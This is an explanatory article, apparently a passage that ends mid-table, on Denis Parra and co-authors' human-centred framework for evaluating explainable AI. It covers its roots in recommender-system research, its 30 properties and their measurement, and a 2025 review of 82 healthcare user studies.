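# Denis Parra and the human-centred evaluation of explainable AI

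## What problem does the framework address, and where did it come from?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that give people reasons for an AI model's outputs. Researchers have invented many such methods but have reached little agreement on how to tell whether the reasons help anyone. Denis Parra, a computer scientist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, and three co-authors proposed a framework for measuring how explanations affect the people who use them. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) set out the framework, and a 2025 review of 82 healthcare user studies revised it. The framework's structure comes from research on recommender systems, the software that selects items such as films or artworks for a particular user.

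### What an explanation is, and how researchers judge one

One example of an explanation comes from *Cardiovascular disease detection* (2025), in which a model put a 62-year-old patient at high risk of a major heart attack. The cardiologists who reviewed the case also received a feature-importance explanation from SHAP, a widely used method. SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the input features. A raised level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, accounted for about 38% of the elevated risk score, more than ten years of type 2 diabetes for 19%, and a family history of early coronary disease for 18%. These percentages describe the model, not the patient, and would look just as precise if the model had learned something false about inflammation.

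The cardiologists found the analysis valuable, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Heart clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) also mostly liked SHAP bar charts, though several found the axis labels and units unclear until they had a short introduction. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), adding explanations to a model's output produced no statistically significant change in health professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Clinicians may like an explanation, misread it or ignore it, so researchers need a procedure for finding out which.

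Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the available procedures into three levels.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the explanation in front of them, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how well explanations written by other people help with the same job.
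- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can stand in for scarce experts. In forward simulation, for example, a participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. A computational metric, meaning a score calculated from the model or the explanation alone, stands in for quality. The number of features in the explanation is a simple one.

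The last of these is by far the cheapest. Doshi-Velez and Kim said it suits cases where earlier experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or the metric, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for situations where human experiments would be unethical. Much of the field seems to have skipped the validation. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which 128, or 0.7%, ran some form of human study. The keyword search included papers that never claimed to help a human reader, so the share is probably higher among papers that did, though it would have to be many times higher to be reassuring.

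Many of the metrics measure correctness, which is how closely the reasons in an explanation match those the model used (the literature often calls this fidelity or faithfulness), but a correct explanation may not help the person reading it. Even if the SHAP percentages above were perfectly correct, the doctor might not know what the units mean, might already have been worried about the diabetes, or might have only a minute to decide.

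Experiments support this. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people heatmaps of the image regions behind a classifier's decision and asked them to help with the classification. On the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, the heatmaps made the human-AI team worse than the AI alone, and automatic scores for the heatmaps correlated poorly with team performance. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports a weak relation between a common faithfulness metric and practical usefulness across three datasets, with some sign that the relation was negative. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, set the correctness of explanations at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% in an artificial task where their 200 participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Some of these differences did not affect how well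 people predicted the AI's decisions.

An explanation still has to be correct, because nobody can learn how a model works from one that misstates how the model reached its output. But a high correctness score does not show that a person will learn anything from the explanation.

### The Knijnenburg framework

Recommender researchers had faced a similar problem earlier. They competed to predict users' ratings more accurately, assuming that users would notice better predictions and be happier as a result. Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues treated this assumption as a hypothesis to test in *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (2012). Their User-Centric Evaluation Framework (the Knijnenburg framework from here on) has six components, four of which form a path.

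The path begins with objective system aspects, which a designer can change, such as the algorithm or the layout. These affect subjective system aspects, which are users' perceptions of them, such as whether the recommendations seem better. Perceptions in turn affect experience, which is the user's own evaluation of the system, the process of choosing and the final choice. Experience and interaction, meaning observable behaviour such as clicks and viewing time, influence each other. The two remaining components are personal characteristics, such as expertise, and situational characteristics, such as the user's current goal or privacy concerns, both of which can affect the outcome whatever the designer does.

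The framework has a separate step for perceptions because a user may not notice a change, or may notice it and not care. Without that step, researchers who get a null result can't tell which happened.

A small trial illustrates this path. Knijnenburg and colleagues had 43 people use a video-clip site for half an hour. The site recommended clips matched to their tastes to 18 of them and random clips to the other 25. Personalisation raised the perceived quality of the recommendations by about 0.7 standard deviations, and higher perceived quality went with more satisfaction and a higher opinion of the system. People who thought the system more effective clicked on fewer clips and spent less time viewing. The personalised group also watched more clips to the end, so the researchers concluded that good recommendations had reduced browsing, although the clicks and viewing times alone would have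 looked like signs of failure. They conceded that random clips were an easy baseline to beat.

The statistical tool behind this is structural equation modelling (SEM), which tests a proposed network of effects in one go. It first combines several questionnaire items into a single inferred variable, such as perceived quality. It then estimates a set of linked regressions, which in the simplest case look like this:

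perceived quality = *a* × personalised + error

satisfaction = *b* × perceived quality + *c* × personalised + error

The effect of personalisation on satisfaction through perceived quality is *a* × *b*, and *c* is its effect by any other route. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.6, personalisation raises satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations through perceived quality. If *c* is indistinguishable from zero, perceived quality accounts for the whole detectable effect.

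Knijnenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment can't establish the direction of every arrow. Researchers assign participants to conditions at random, so nothing a participant feels can have caused the assignment, and the direction of the first arrow is secure. Random assignment doesn't settle the direction between two questionnaire answers. "Quality causes satisfaction" and "satisfaction causes quality" fit the data equally well, so researchers choose the direction based on theory.

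### From art recommendations to explanations

Parra came to XAI from recommender interfaces. He lists among his earlier projects TalkExplorer, SetFusion (which recommended conference papers) and Moodplay (which recommended musicians). In a 2022 keynote, he compared two decades of visual interfaces for recommenders with newer ones for XAI. In *Denis Parra was keynote speaker at Workshop APEx-UI 2022*, Cenia quotes him as objecting that XAI methods give everyone the same answer, even though nobody explains physics to a school pupil and a physics undergraduate in the same detail.

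The clearest link between the two fields is a pair of experiments on recommending art. Three publications cover them, which can make the evidence look larger than it is. *Towards Explanations for Visual Recommender Systems of Artistic Images* (Dominguez, Messina and colleagues, 2018) first reported an experiment with 121 people. *The Effect of Explanations and Algorithmic Accuracy on Visual Recommender Systems* (Dominguez, Messina and colleagues, 2019) added an SEM analysis built on the Knijnenburg framework. *Algorithmic and HCI aspects for explaining recommendations of artistic images* (Dominguez, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 2020) reported the same experiment again as study 1 and added a new study 2.

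The pictures came from UGallery, an online shop for original works. Participants, recruited on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, first "liked" at least ten pictures. Two algorithms then recommended similar ones. The first compared images using 4,096 numbers from a deep neural network (DNN). It predicts preferences well, but people cannot interpret the numbers. The second, attractiveness visual features (AVF), used seven qualities that people can understand, such as brightness, saturation and sharpness, but predicted preferences less well. Every participant rated ten recommendations from each algorithm, in random order, and answered a survey after each set.

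Three groups of participants each used a different interface. The first group saw no explanations. The second saw, beside each recommendation, the three most similar pictures they had liked. The third saw a bar chart of the visual features and the single most similar picture when the recommendations came from AVF. When they came from the DNN, this group also saw the three similar pictures, because a chart of the DNN's 4,096 unlabelled numbers would explain nothing. Of the 200 people who finished, 121 passed the attention checks. Their average answers, out of 100, were as follows.

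| Interface | Understood why: DNN / AVF | Matched my interests: DNN / AVF | Trusted the recommendations: DNN / AVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.2 / 51.4 | 69.0 / 53.6 | 69.3 / 63.7 |
| Three similar pictures | 83.5 / 74.0 | 80.0 / 61.7 | 75.9 / 62.7 |
| Three similar pictures (DNN), bar chart (AVF) | 84.2 / 70.4 | 82.3 / 56.2 | 77.7 / 55.4 |

Explanations raised people's sense of understanding by 17 to 23 points under both algorithms, and those gains were statistically significant. Trust behaved differently. It was somewhat higher with explanations under the DNN, flat under AVF with similar pictures, and eight points lower under AVF with the bar chart, the most transparent condition of all. Dominguez and colleagues' reading is that people could see why the system had picked a picture and could also see that the picture did not suit them. (The 2019 text illustrates the point with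 figures from the "use again" column by mistake; the trust scores are those in the table.)

These results suggest, but do not prove, that the effect of an explanation depends on the underlying algorithm. The trust gap between the algorithms was 6 points and not significant without explanations, but 13 and 22 points and significant in the two groups with them. Showing that these gaps differ requires a test for an interaction, and the SEM analysis found no significant interactions. Trust also did not differ significantly between interfaces under either algorithm. Two groups saw identical explanations for the DNN, yet their average satisfaction with the interface was 76.6 and 69.9, which gives a rough idea of the noise in the experiment. The safest conclusion is that explanations did not make up for weak recommendations.

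The structural equation model fitted the data well and accounted for 70% of the variation in satisfaction. Explanations and the better algorithm both increased understanding, which increased satisfaction directly and through trust. Neither explanations nor the algorithm affected trust directly. Trust's effect on satisfaction was almost three times that of understanding, while effort lowered both trust and understanding. Explanations also made people spend longer, and longer sessions were associated with higher satisfaction. The authors suggest that users need time to absorb explanations. Layout may partly explain the extra time, because the plain interface showed five pictures per row and the others showed one.

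Study 2 used a single neural algorithm and explained each recommendation by showing the most similar picture the user had liked. It compared phones with desktop computers, and explanations that were always visible with explanations that users could open or hide. Contrary to the authors' expectation, how the explanations were displayed had no significant effect on any variable in the statistical model among the 177 valid participants. The device mattered mainly at the start, when phone users spent less time picking pictures they liked. Shorter picking time was associated with higher ratings later. Trust again had the strongest effect on satisfaction, ten times that of understanding. Study 2 cannot show whether having explanations helps, because every participant had access to them. The authors also call the fit of the model mediocre.

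The direction of the link between trust and understanding differs between the two studies' models, which deserves more attention than the article gives it. In study 1's model, understanding leads to trust, whereas in study 2's model, trust is a characteristic the user already has, and it leads to understanding. Both directions are reasonable, and the data could not show which is correct. Anyone who applies this method to explanations will face the same problem.

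### Chile and Leuven

By then Parra had a larger project under way, funded by Fondecyt, a Chilean public research fund. HAIVis, the research group he leads, describes it in *Harnessing Information Visualization and Interactivity to Develop Interfaces for Explainable AI*. HAIVis argues that most XAI research had focused on algorithms, "neglecting the human side of the explanations", and that few researchers tested explanations with real users. It proposes a framework for designing interactive visual interfaces, with user studies in healthcare. One planned application was predicting which patients would return to hospital, which is also the worked example in the 2023 paper. A framework for evaluating explanations differs from one for designing interfaces, but both address the same neglect of users.

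The project and the framework also share people. Parra was the project's principal investigator, Katrien Verbert of KU Leuven was a collaborator, and Ivania Donoso-Guzmán was a doctoral student. Parra and Verbert had published together on visualising recommendations as early as 2013. Donoso-Guzmán, who co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 art papers, is the first author of the 2023 framework. She wrote it while Parra and Verbert were jointly supervising her doctorate, and she was affiliated with both universities. The fourth author, Jeroen Ooge, was also at Leuven. Parra spent April to September 2023 there on sabbatical, working on XAI and on generating text reports from medical images. The collaboration on the framework predates this visit, since the literature search behind it dates from October 2022.

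Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues chose the Knijnenburg framework because it lets researchers report that one system gives a better experience than another and explain why. They had to adapt it because a recommender selects an existing object, whereas an XAI method generates a new one. They therefore added a component for the quality of the explanation itself.

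## What does the 2023 framework measure, and how is it used?

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues presented the framework in July 2023 at a conference on XAI in Lisbon. It consists of 30 properties, proposed effects between them and a catalogue of ways to measure them. Each property is a measurable characteristic of an explanation, the system behind it or the user's experience. The catalogue includes both computational metrics and questionnaires because the researchers wanted to combine the two kinds of evidence.

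### How the authors built it

The properties come from definitions that other researchers had published. In October 2022 the authors searched Google Scholar for work on explainable or interpretable AI, published from 2017 onwards, with a word such as "evaluation", "metrics" or "properties" in the title. The search returned about 5,970 results. They read the titles page by page and stopped at page 25, the first with nothing relevant on it, so they did not check most of the results. They kept 80 works based on their titles, then narrowed these to 19 after reading the abstracts and, where in doubt, the full papers. References in those works, plus a review of explanations in recommender systems, brought the final set to 29.

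That is a small base for a framework described as "comprehensive" in its title. The search could easily have missed a study of whether doctors trust explanations if the study's title contained none of the chosen words.

The authors then used grounded theory, a method from social science in which researchers develop categories from the texts themselves. They marked passages that defined a property, described a measurement or linked two properties. They gave each definition the label that fitted it best, even if its original author had used a different one. Finally, they connected the properties and assigned each to a conceptual component, a group of related properties.

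Much of this work consisted of merging properties. Carvalho and colleagues, for instance, had used "representativeness" in evaluations without users and "general and probable" in evaluations with users, although both terms concerned how many cases the same causes could explain. The 2023 framework treats them as one property. Such decisions involve judgement, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) later changed some of the boundaries between properties.

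### The 30 properties

| Conceptual component | Properties |
|---|---|
| Objective system aspects (6) | AI model performance, AI model certainty, certainty of the XAI method, continuity, separability, consistency |
| Explanation aspects (8) | Necessity, sufficiency, correctness, completeness, contrastivity, size, structure, representativeness |
| Subjective system aspects (7) | Explanation power, form of cognitive chunks, information expectedness, perceived model competence, cognitive load, relevance to the task, alignment with situational context |
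| User experience (6) | Curiosity, satisfaction, trust, understanding, usefulness, controllability |
| Interaction (3) | Efficiency, performance, reliance |

The less obvious definitions are easier to understand with the paper's example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days.

Among the objective system aspects, continuity means that similar patients get similar explanations, and separability means that different patients get different ones. The authors began with a single property and split it when they saw that continuity doesn't guarantee separability. A method that gave every patient the same explanation would have perfect continuity but no separability. Consistency means that running the XAI method again should give much the same result, despite any randomness in the method.

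The 2023 framework adds a component called explanation aspects to the Knijnenburg framework, because an XAI method generates the explanation that the user sees. The explanation may list a reason that the model never used, leave out one that mattered or include too much detail. These faults exist before anyone reads the explanation, so a separate component lets researchers record them and then check whether users noticed them.

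Correctness and completeness resemble precision and recall, two standard measures of how well a search finds what it should. Suppose the readmission model relied on age, previous admissions, kidney function and number of medicines, while the explanation lists age, previous admissions and blood pressure. Two of the three listed reasons are real, so correctness is 2/3. Only two of the four real reasons appear, so completeness is 1/2. (Actual metrics are more complicated, since models give features different weights.)

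An explanation meets the necessity criterion if changing the causes it names changes the prediction, and the sufficiency criterion requires that changing all the other inputs does not. The paper's definition of sufficiency also requires the explanation to omit causes that don't affect the prediction. This is a separate requirement, because an explanation that listed every feature would leave no other inputs to change and so would meet the first condition, even though many of those features could be irrelevant. Contrastivity requires different reasons for alternative predictions, such as "will return" and "will not return".

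Some of the subjective system aspects have rather opaque names.

- **Explanation power** is whether the selected causes help the user understand what the model considered.
- **Form of cognitive chunks** concerns the units in which the user receives information, such as a single blood result or a broader idea like "poor kidney function".
- **Information expectedness** is how far the explanation surprises the user. The authors merged plausibility, agreement with prior beliefs and novelty into it, on the grounds that all three lie on one scale. An explanation with no surprises adds nothing, while one with too many is likely to put the user off.
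- **Relevance to the task** is whether the explanation helps with the job, for example by pointing to something that staff can act on before discharge.
- **Alignment with situational context** is whether it suits the circumstances. A complex chart may be relevant and still be useless to a nurse with a minute to spare.

The framework defines trust as the user's perceived confidence in the system's competence, and reliance as the user's willingness to hand control of a task to the system. Neither definition depends on whether the system warrants that trust or reliance. Performance measures how well the user does the task when given the system's prediction and explanation.

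The framework separates usefulness from understanding less clearly. It defines usefulness as whether the explanation helps the user understand the prediction, and understanding as the ability to interpret the system's output correctly. A doctor who agrees that "the explanation helped me understand" could be reporting either. If answers about both properties rise and fall together, their effects will be hard to separate in a statistical model.

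### Four places to take a measurement

The authors also sort measurements by explanation element, the stage at which a researcher takes the measurement. They adapted this from the computer scientist Tim Miller, who describes explanation as a cognitive process, a product and a social process. They divided the product in two because some metrics work only for one kind of presentation. For example, BLEU, a score that compares generated text with reference text, can't be used to judge a bar chart.

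In the hospital example, generation is the calculation that selects the causes. Abstraction is the resulting list of features and values, before anyone has decided how to display it. Format is the chart or text, and communication is a doctor reading it. A property may have measurements at several of these elements, as a few entries in the paper's catalogue show.

| Property | Generation | Abstraction | Format | Communication |
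|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compare the method's parameters across runs | Compare explanations of one case across runs | None | None |
| Correctness | Check how far the method looks inside the model | Scramble the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes | Count invalid rules | None |
| Form of cognitive chunks | None | Check whether each unit matches one recognisable concept | Score generated text with BLEU | Ask users whether the units seem coherent |
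| Information expectedness | None | Compare the explanation with domain knowledge | None | Questionnaire |
| Trust | None | None | None | Questionnaire |

Because the framework separates properties from measurements, researchers can ask less of clinicians who have little time. They can calculate explanation power and the form of cognitive chunks from the explanation, and use the questionnaire only for curiosity and understanding. Measuring any property of user experience and interaction requires users. Of the eight explanation aspects, only structure has a listed measurement that involves users, so checking whether an explanation is correct still requires a computational metric.

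The framework's use of metrics for users' perceptions is more questionable. Knijnenburg and Willemsen had recommended questionnaires for subjective system aspects, but the framework uses published metrics as proxies for four of the seven. An explanation that agrees with a medical textbook may still surprise a particular nurse. In the heatmap experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, automatic scores tracked team performance poorly, which is a reason to test each proxy before depending on it.

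Donoso-Guzmán, the first author, included such tests in her doctoral plan. In *Designing an evaluation framework for eXplainable AI in the Healthcare domain*, she proposed to build a software package for the metrics, apply them to the explanations participants saw, and compare the scores with participants' questionnaire answers. She intended to do this outside healthcare, for instance with recommender systems, where participants are easier to find.

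The catalogue includes only procedures that produce a number, and it leaves out interviews and experimental tasks. It lists only questionnaires for measuring understanding. Unless the questions test comprehension, someone who confidently misreads a chart will get a high score.

### From relations to hypotheses

To help explain why one explanation works better than another, the framework also includes proposed effects between its 30 properties, which researchers can test with SEM. Some of these effects come from earlier publications, while others are inferred from the definitions, and each is labelled accordingly.

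Some relations come from earlier publications, including the claims that mental effort makes an explanation harder to understand, that necessary causes increase explanation power, and that people who think a model competent are more likely to trust it. The authors inferred others, including that representative explanations are quicker to understand, that relevance to the task encourages reliance, and that correctness could increase trust. The last inference has no citation, although it is very important to the framework because it links the quality of an explanation to the user's response.

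Size shows how published and inferred relations combine. Earlier work says that the amount of information affects how easily people understand an explanation. The authors suggest that cognitive load may carry this effect, which a researcher could write as:

cognitive load = *a* × size + error

understanding = *b* × cognitive load + *c* × size + error

If the suggestion is right, longer explanations take more effort (*a* is positive), that effort reduces understanding (*b* is negative), and length has little other effect on understanding (*c* is close to zero). A large negative *c* would mean that length reduces understanding in some way other than through effort.

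Other relations don't fit a straight line. According to earlier work, curiosity is highest at a moderate size and falls when an explanation contains too little or too much. The equation then needs a squared term:

curiosity = *d* × size + *e* × size² + error

Here *e* should be negative, with the peak at a size of −*d*/(2*e*). A researcher who left out the squared term might find no effect, because the rising and falling halves could cancel out.

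A citation for an arrow also doesn't guarantee that anyone has measured that exact effect. For the effect of model performance on trust, the authors cite the art experiment by Dominguez and colleagues, among other work. In that experiment, the better algorithm affected trust only through understanding, so a single arrow from performance to trust would leave out understanding.

Like the art studies, the framework also leaves unclear whether understanding leads to trust or trust leads to understanding. The paper cites a claim that users lose trust when they can't understand a system's behaviour, and another that trust shapes the mental model users form of it. Both may be true. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure people's understanding and trust repeatedly, or find a way to change one without changing the other.

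### The hospital example

The paper illustrates the whole procedure with the readmission model. A force plot displays each patient's SHAP values as arrows pushing the predicted risk up or down from a baseline. Medical staff look at the prediction and the plot, then decide whether to discharge the patient. The example is hypothetical and has no results.

The researchers first choose what they ultimately care about. Because the system supports decisions, they select trust, controllability and understanding. They add reliance and performance as likely signs of whether staff will adopt it.

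Next come properties that might affect those five. The authors pick twelve:

- AI model performance, certainty of the XAI method and continuity
- size, structure and representativeness
- form of cognitive chunks, information expectedness, cognitive load, perceived model competence and alignment with situational context
- curiosity

The researchers then choose measurements from the catalogue. Eight of the 17 properties can be measured without users. To measure continuity, for example, the researchers make small changes to a patient's data and check whether the explanation stays similar. The other nine properties require staff, who might fill in a trust scale and NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers average the metric scores over the individual explanations, give out the questionnaires at the end and analyse all the results with structural equation modelling (SEM).

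Correctness and completeness are not among the 17. The omission of correctness is hard to justify, even by the authors' own reasoning, because their table of relations links it to trust, one of the five targets. The example also omits contrastivity, separability and explanation power, which the table links to understanding; relevance, which it links to reliance; and usefulness, which it links to performance. Lack of published support can't be the only reason for these omissions, because the example includes representativeness, whose link to understanding is also inferred.

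The source for the target properties doesn't support the omission either. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers to rate the importance of 12 criteria in different situations. For decision support, faithfulness (their term for correctness) scored 4.22 out of 5, third behind communicating the model's uncertainty (4.31) and being open about the explanation's limits (4.24). The differences between these three scores are too small to mean much. Completeness came tenth with 3.34, so there is a better case for leaving it out.

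Trust was not one of the 12 criteria. The nearest equivalents to understanding and controllability were comprehensibility and interactivity, which ranked fourth and fifth. The framework's choice of targets is therefore partly a matter of interpretation. Liao and colleagues also asked for opinions about imagined situations, and they warn that people may behave differently in real ones.

Researchers can check correctness without taking any of the clinicians' time, so adding this check to the example would take little extra effort. Without it, they would have to hope that staff could spot a false explanation themselves, and a later section examines whether staff can.

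The example also leaves out a statistical requirement. SEM can estimate the effect of a property only if that property varies. With one model, AI model performance is the same for every participant. If everyone also sees the same patients and force plots, the average size and continuity scores are identical too, so SEM can't estimate the effects of any of these properties. Researchers would need several models or explanation designs, or different cases for different participants. The future work proposed in the paper, a comparison of two visualisations of SHAP, comes close to this.

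Testing more conditions requires more participants. The art experiments could use crowd workers, but few hospitals could spare a hundred clinicians. For the clinical stage of her doctorate, Donoso-Guzmán planned to interview at least five people and then test the complete framework quantitatively.

### Gaps that the authors acknowledge

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had not validated the framework with users when they published it. They say future studies should test the metrics, properties and proposed effects. They also note that nobody had surveyed how mature each measurement was, so a researcher choosing from the catalogue can't tell a well-tested scale from a recent proposal. They concede that there was not yet a proven way to calculate the certainty of the AI model or of the XAI method.

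Questionnaires need their own validation, and for this the doctoral plan proposes confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether the questions meant to capture one property behave as if they measure the same thing. Two years later, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues were still calling for studies to establish which measurements are best.

The framework also keeps the Knijnenburg framework's components for personal and situational characteristics but lists no properties under them, because the literature yielded only a few very general ones. Leaving these characteristics out could distort the results of a hospital study. If experienced doctors trusted the model less than junior doctors did and also made better discharge decisions, an analysis that ignored experience would find that lower trust went with better performance. Researchers might then conclude that trust harmed performance, when the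 difference came from the doctors' experience.

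## What did 82 healthcare studies show, and how did they change the framework?

The 2023 framework came from published definitions and had not yet been checked against what researchers do when they test explanations with people. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues did this for healthcare in their 2025 review. Parra and Verbert were co-authors again, joined by three researchers from Leuven and Brussels. As of December 2026, the review still appears to be a preprint.

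### How the authors chose and coded the studies

On 15 May 2024 the authors searched five databases (Scopus, Web of Science, ACM, IEEE and PubMed) for papers that combined terms for explainable AI and user evaluation. They found 13,860 records, 5,633 of them duplicates, and narrowed these to 1,346 papers by screening titles and abstracts. Of those, 274 were eligible healthcare papers, and 82 passed the final check. Of the 192 that failed, 84 had no user study and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation.

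The healthcare review included only studies with a working AI model and a computer-generated explanation, on the grounds that designers have to work around the limits of real models and XAI methods. This ruled out "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which researchers simulate the AI. Researchers often run such studies early in development, so the review has less to offer on that stage. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review by Kim and colleagues of 73 user studies from many fields, included simulated systems but left out predictions about images, which feature in 27 of the 82 healthcare studies. Like the healthcare review, it found no standard approach to evaluating XAI with users, so the inconsistency probably doesn't come from how either team selected papers.

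Three researchers then coded the 82 papers, using the 30 properties of the 2023 framework as labels. They coded each measure by the content of its questions, not by the name the study gave it. A "satisfaction" question about whether users understood the chart would count as understanding. This makes studies comparable, but it depends heavily on the coders' judgement. For example, in their methods section, the authors describe users who checked highlighted sentences against their own expectations and label the passage "information correctness", which they define elsewhere as agreement with medical knowledge. Their results table lists the same study under "information expectedness", which fits much better.

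### What the studies measured

Of the 82 studies, 41 were purely quantitative, 10 were purely qualitative and 31 mixed the two. Fifty evaluated explanations meant to support a decision. Participants had formal medical knowledge in 75 of the 82 studies, whereas only three studies examined how people with a particular condition responded to explanations. The studies measured some properties far more often than others.

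| Property | Studies that covered it, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | about 30 |
| Usefulness | 27 |
| Information expectedness | 25 |
| Performance | 23 |
| Confidence in a decision | 22 |
| Cognitive load | 20 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Reliance | 2 |
| Correctness | 1 |
| Consistency, separability | 0 |

(The paper gives both 30 and 31 for trust.)

Only two of the 33 studies of understanding used questionnaires to test users' mental models, meaning their picture of how the system works. One more asked open questions about it. Seventeen relied solely on users' own reports, which surprised the authors because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. How often studies measured understanding is therefore a poor guide to whether clinicians understood the systems.

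Only one of the 82 studies measured correctness, meaning whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning. Some teams may have checked this beforehand and published the result elsewhere. The authors suggest something similar for consistency and separability, which they think researchers should assess before involving users. But readers of the other 81 papers would usually have to assume the explanations were correct.

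Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that satisfaction matters less in healthcare than general frameworks imply, since about three times as many studies measured understanding or trust. This doesn't follow, because the study counts only show what researchers chose to measure. By the same logic, correctness would hardly matter at all, since few studies measured it.

The count for reliance is low partly because of how the authors defined it. Some researchers measured how far users changed their decisions after seeing the AI's output and called this reliance. The authors reclassified it as explanation power, because a doctor who changes her mind has not handed over control. They also suggest that the count is low because most studies tested a prototype only once, while reliance develops over repeated use, and because nobody has settled who is responsible when a doctor follows a bad recommendation.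 Participants in one study said they were "concerned with liability and responsibility".

### Eighty-five relations, thinly supported

The authors also looked for evidence that one property affects another. They found 85 relations in 34 papers, mostly between users' perceptions and their experience. In one reviewed study, Pisirir and colleagues compared a narrative explanation with one in bullet points and found that the structure affected cognitive load, confidence and trust. In a study of sleep recordings, a participant who disagreed with the AI went back to the recording to check her own reasoning. The authors interpreted this as a sign that the unexpected prediction had made her curious.

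These relations are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In quantitative studies, the authors recorded a relation only if its correlation was statistically significant. A relation that one study found and five others failed to find would therefore look the same on their chart as one that a single study had tested successfully. Small studies make this worse. The smallest correlation that reaches significance is

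*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

where *n* is the number of participants and *t* is the usual cut-off for significance, about 2.14 for 16 people. That gives *r* ≈ 0.50, which is a strong correlation by the standards of behavioural research. With 35 people the threshold is still about 0.33. A small study will miss most modest effects, and those it does report will tend to be exaggerated.

For qualitative studies, the authors recorded a relation when a paper described one property as affecting another. Such descriptions can reveal a mechanism that no questionnaire covered, but they don't show how common or strong the effect is. Correlations, meanwhile, can't show whether understanding leads to trust or the reverse.

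Some results conflict. Senior doctors performed better than junior ones in one study, but another found no significant difference. A third found that when explanations were added to the AI's prediction, experienced doctors gained the most and the least experienced had the largest decline. An average across all participants in that study could have hidden both effects. The authors also cite one study as finding that explanations were less useful for harder cases, and later cite it for the opposite finding.

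### What changed in the framework

The revised framework splits **understanding** into understanding the explanation and understanding the model's behaviour, because researchers had been asking about both. A questionnaire for CORONET, a system used for triage, included one question on whether a scatterplot was easy to interpret, which concerns the explanation, and another on whether users knew when the system might be wrong, which concerns the model's behaviour. In another study, most experts could read the charts and pick out the influential features but still felt that the model had not been explained, a difference that a single score for understanding would have hidden.

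They merged **continuity** into **representativeness**, which now means how similar the explanations are for similar cases. They had previously treated continuity as a feature of the XAI method and representativeness as closer to what users perceive, but they decided that both measured the same thing. However, the merger loses the distinction between how stable explanations are and how many cases each one covers. In 2023, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues listed the share of cases to which one explanation applies as the metric for representativeness. A rule that covers 300 patients scores well on that metric. SHAP values that shift slightly from patient to patient are stable, but there may be no single set of values that applies to many patients.

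The definition of **explanation power** changed the most, from whether the chosen reasons help the user understand what the model considered to whether they can make the user accept the prediction. Six studies measured it by how much users changed their own predictions after seeing the explanation, and four by how often users agreed with the system or how far their view of its output shifted. The new definition separates explanation power from understanding, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction would also score highly.

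The definition of **usefulness** also changed, because it had overlapped with understanding. Usefulness now means helping the user achieve a goal. This removes the overlap with understanding but creates one with relevance to the task, which is defined as the explanation's "usefulness to the user's task".

Several properties are new.

| New property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Information correctness | Whether the explanation is true according to medical knowledge |
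| Prediction expectedness | Whether the user anticipated the AI's prediction |
| Perceived user performance | How competent users think they are at the task |
| Confidence | How sure users are that a decision is correct |
| Intention to use | Whether users would want the explanation in future |
| Variance in user decisions | How far different users agree with one another |
| Domain experience | The user's knowledge and practice in the field |
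| Attitude towards AI | How inclined the user is to work with AI |
| Case difficulty | How complex the case is |

A doctor's confidence in a decision is separate from her trust in the system, though the two are easily confused. She may trust the system in general and still be unsure about today's diagnosis, or distrust it and be certain of her own judgement. Variance in user decisions matters in medicine because one aim of decision support is to standardise care. Low variance is good only if performance is good too, since doctors could all agree on the wrong treatment.

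Information correctness differs from two older properties, correctness and information expectedness. Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and its explanation points to a cloudy area in the left lung. If the area is actually in the right lung, information correctness is low. If the anatomy is right but the model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, correctness is low. If a radiologist would have looked somewhere else, information expectedness is low. Eleven studies covered information correctness, and the researchers expect it to matter more as generative AI produces more explanations, since these can contain invented details.

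The last three rows of the table begin to fill the components for personal and situational characteristics, which the 2023 framework had left empty. The authors also added an arrow from personal characteristics to explanation aspects, based on one qualitative study. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser's *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020) found that experience affected the size and structure of explanations. The arrow makes sense when designers tailor explanations to their readers, but a doctor's experience can't change the length of an existing chart.

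### Choosing what to measure

Researchers need a way to choose among about 40 properties. The authors propose a model with four layers, in which the decisions in each layer limit those in the next. The hypothetical example below applies this model to the system that Barda and colleagues studied, which predicts whether a child in intensive care will die in hospital and uses SHAP to explain its predictions.

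| Layer | Decisions for the intensive-care system | Properties to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Domain context | Nurses and doctors assess a child's risk from hospital records | Relevance to the task, alignment with context, case difficulty, trust |
| AI context | A tree-based model supports their decisions | Performance, confidence, efficiency, reliance |
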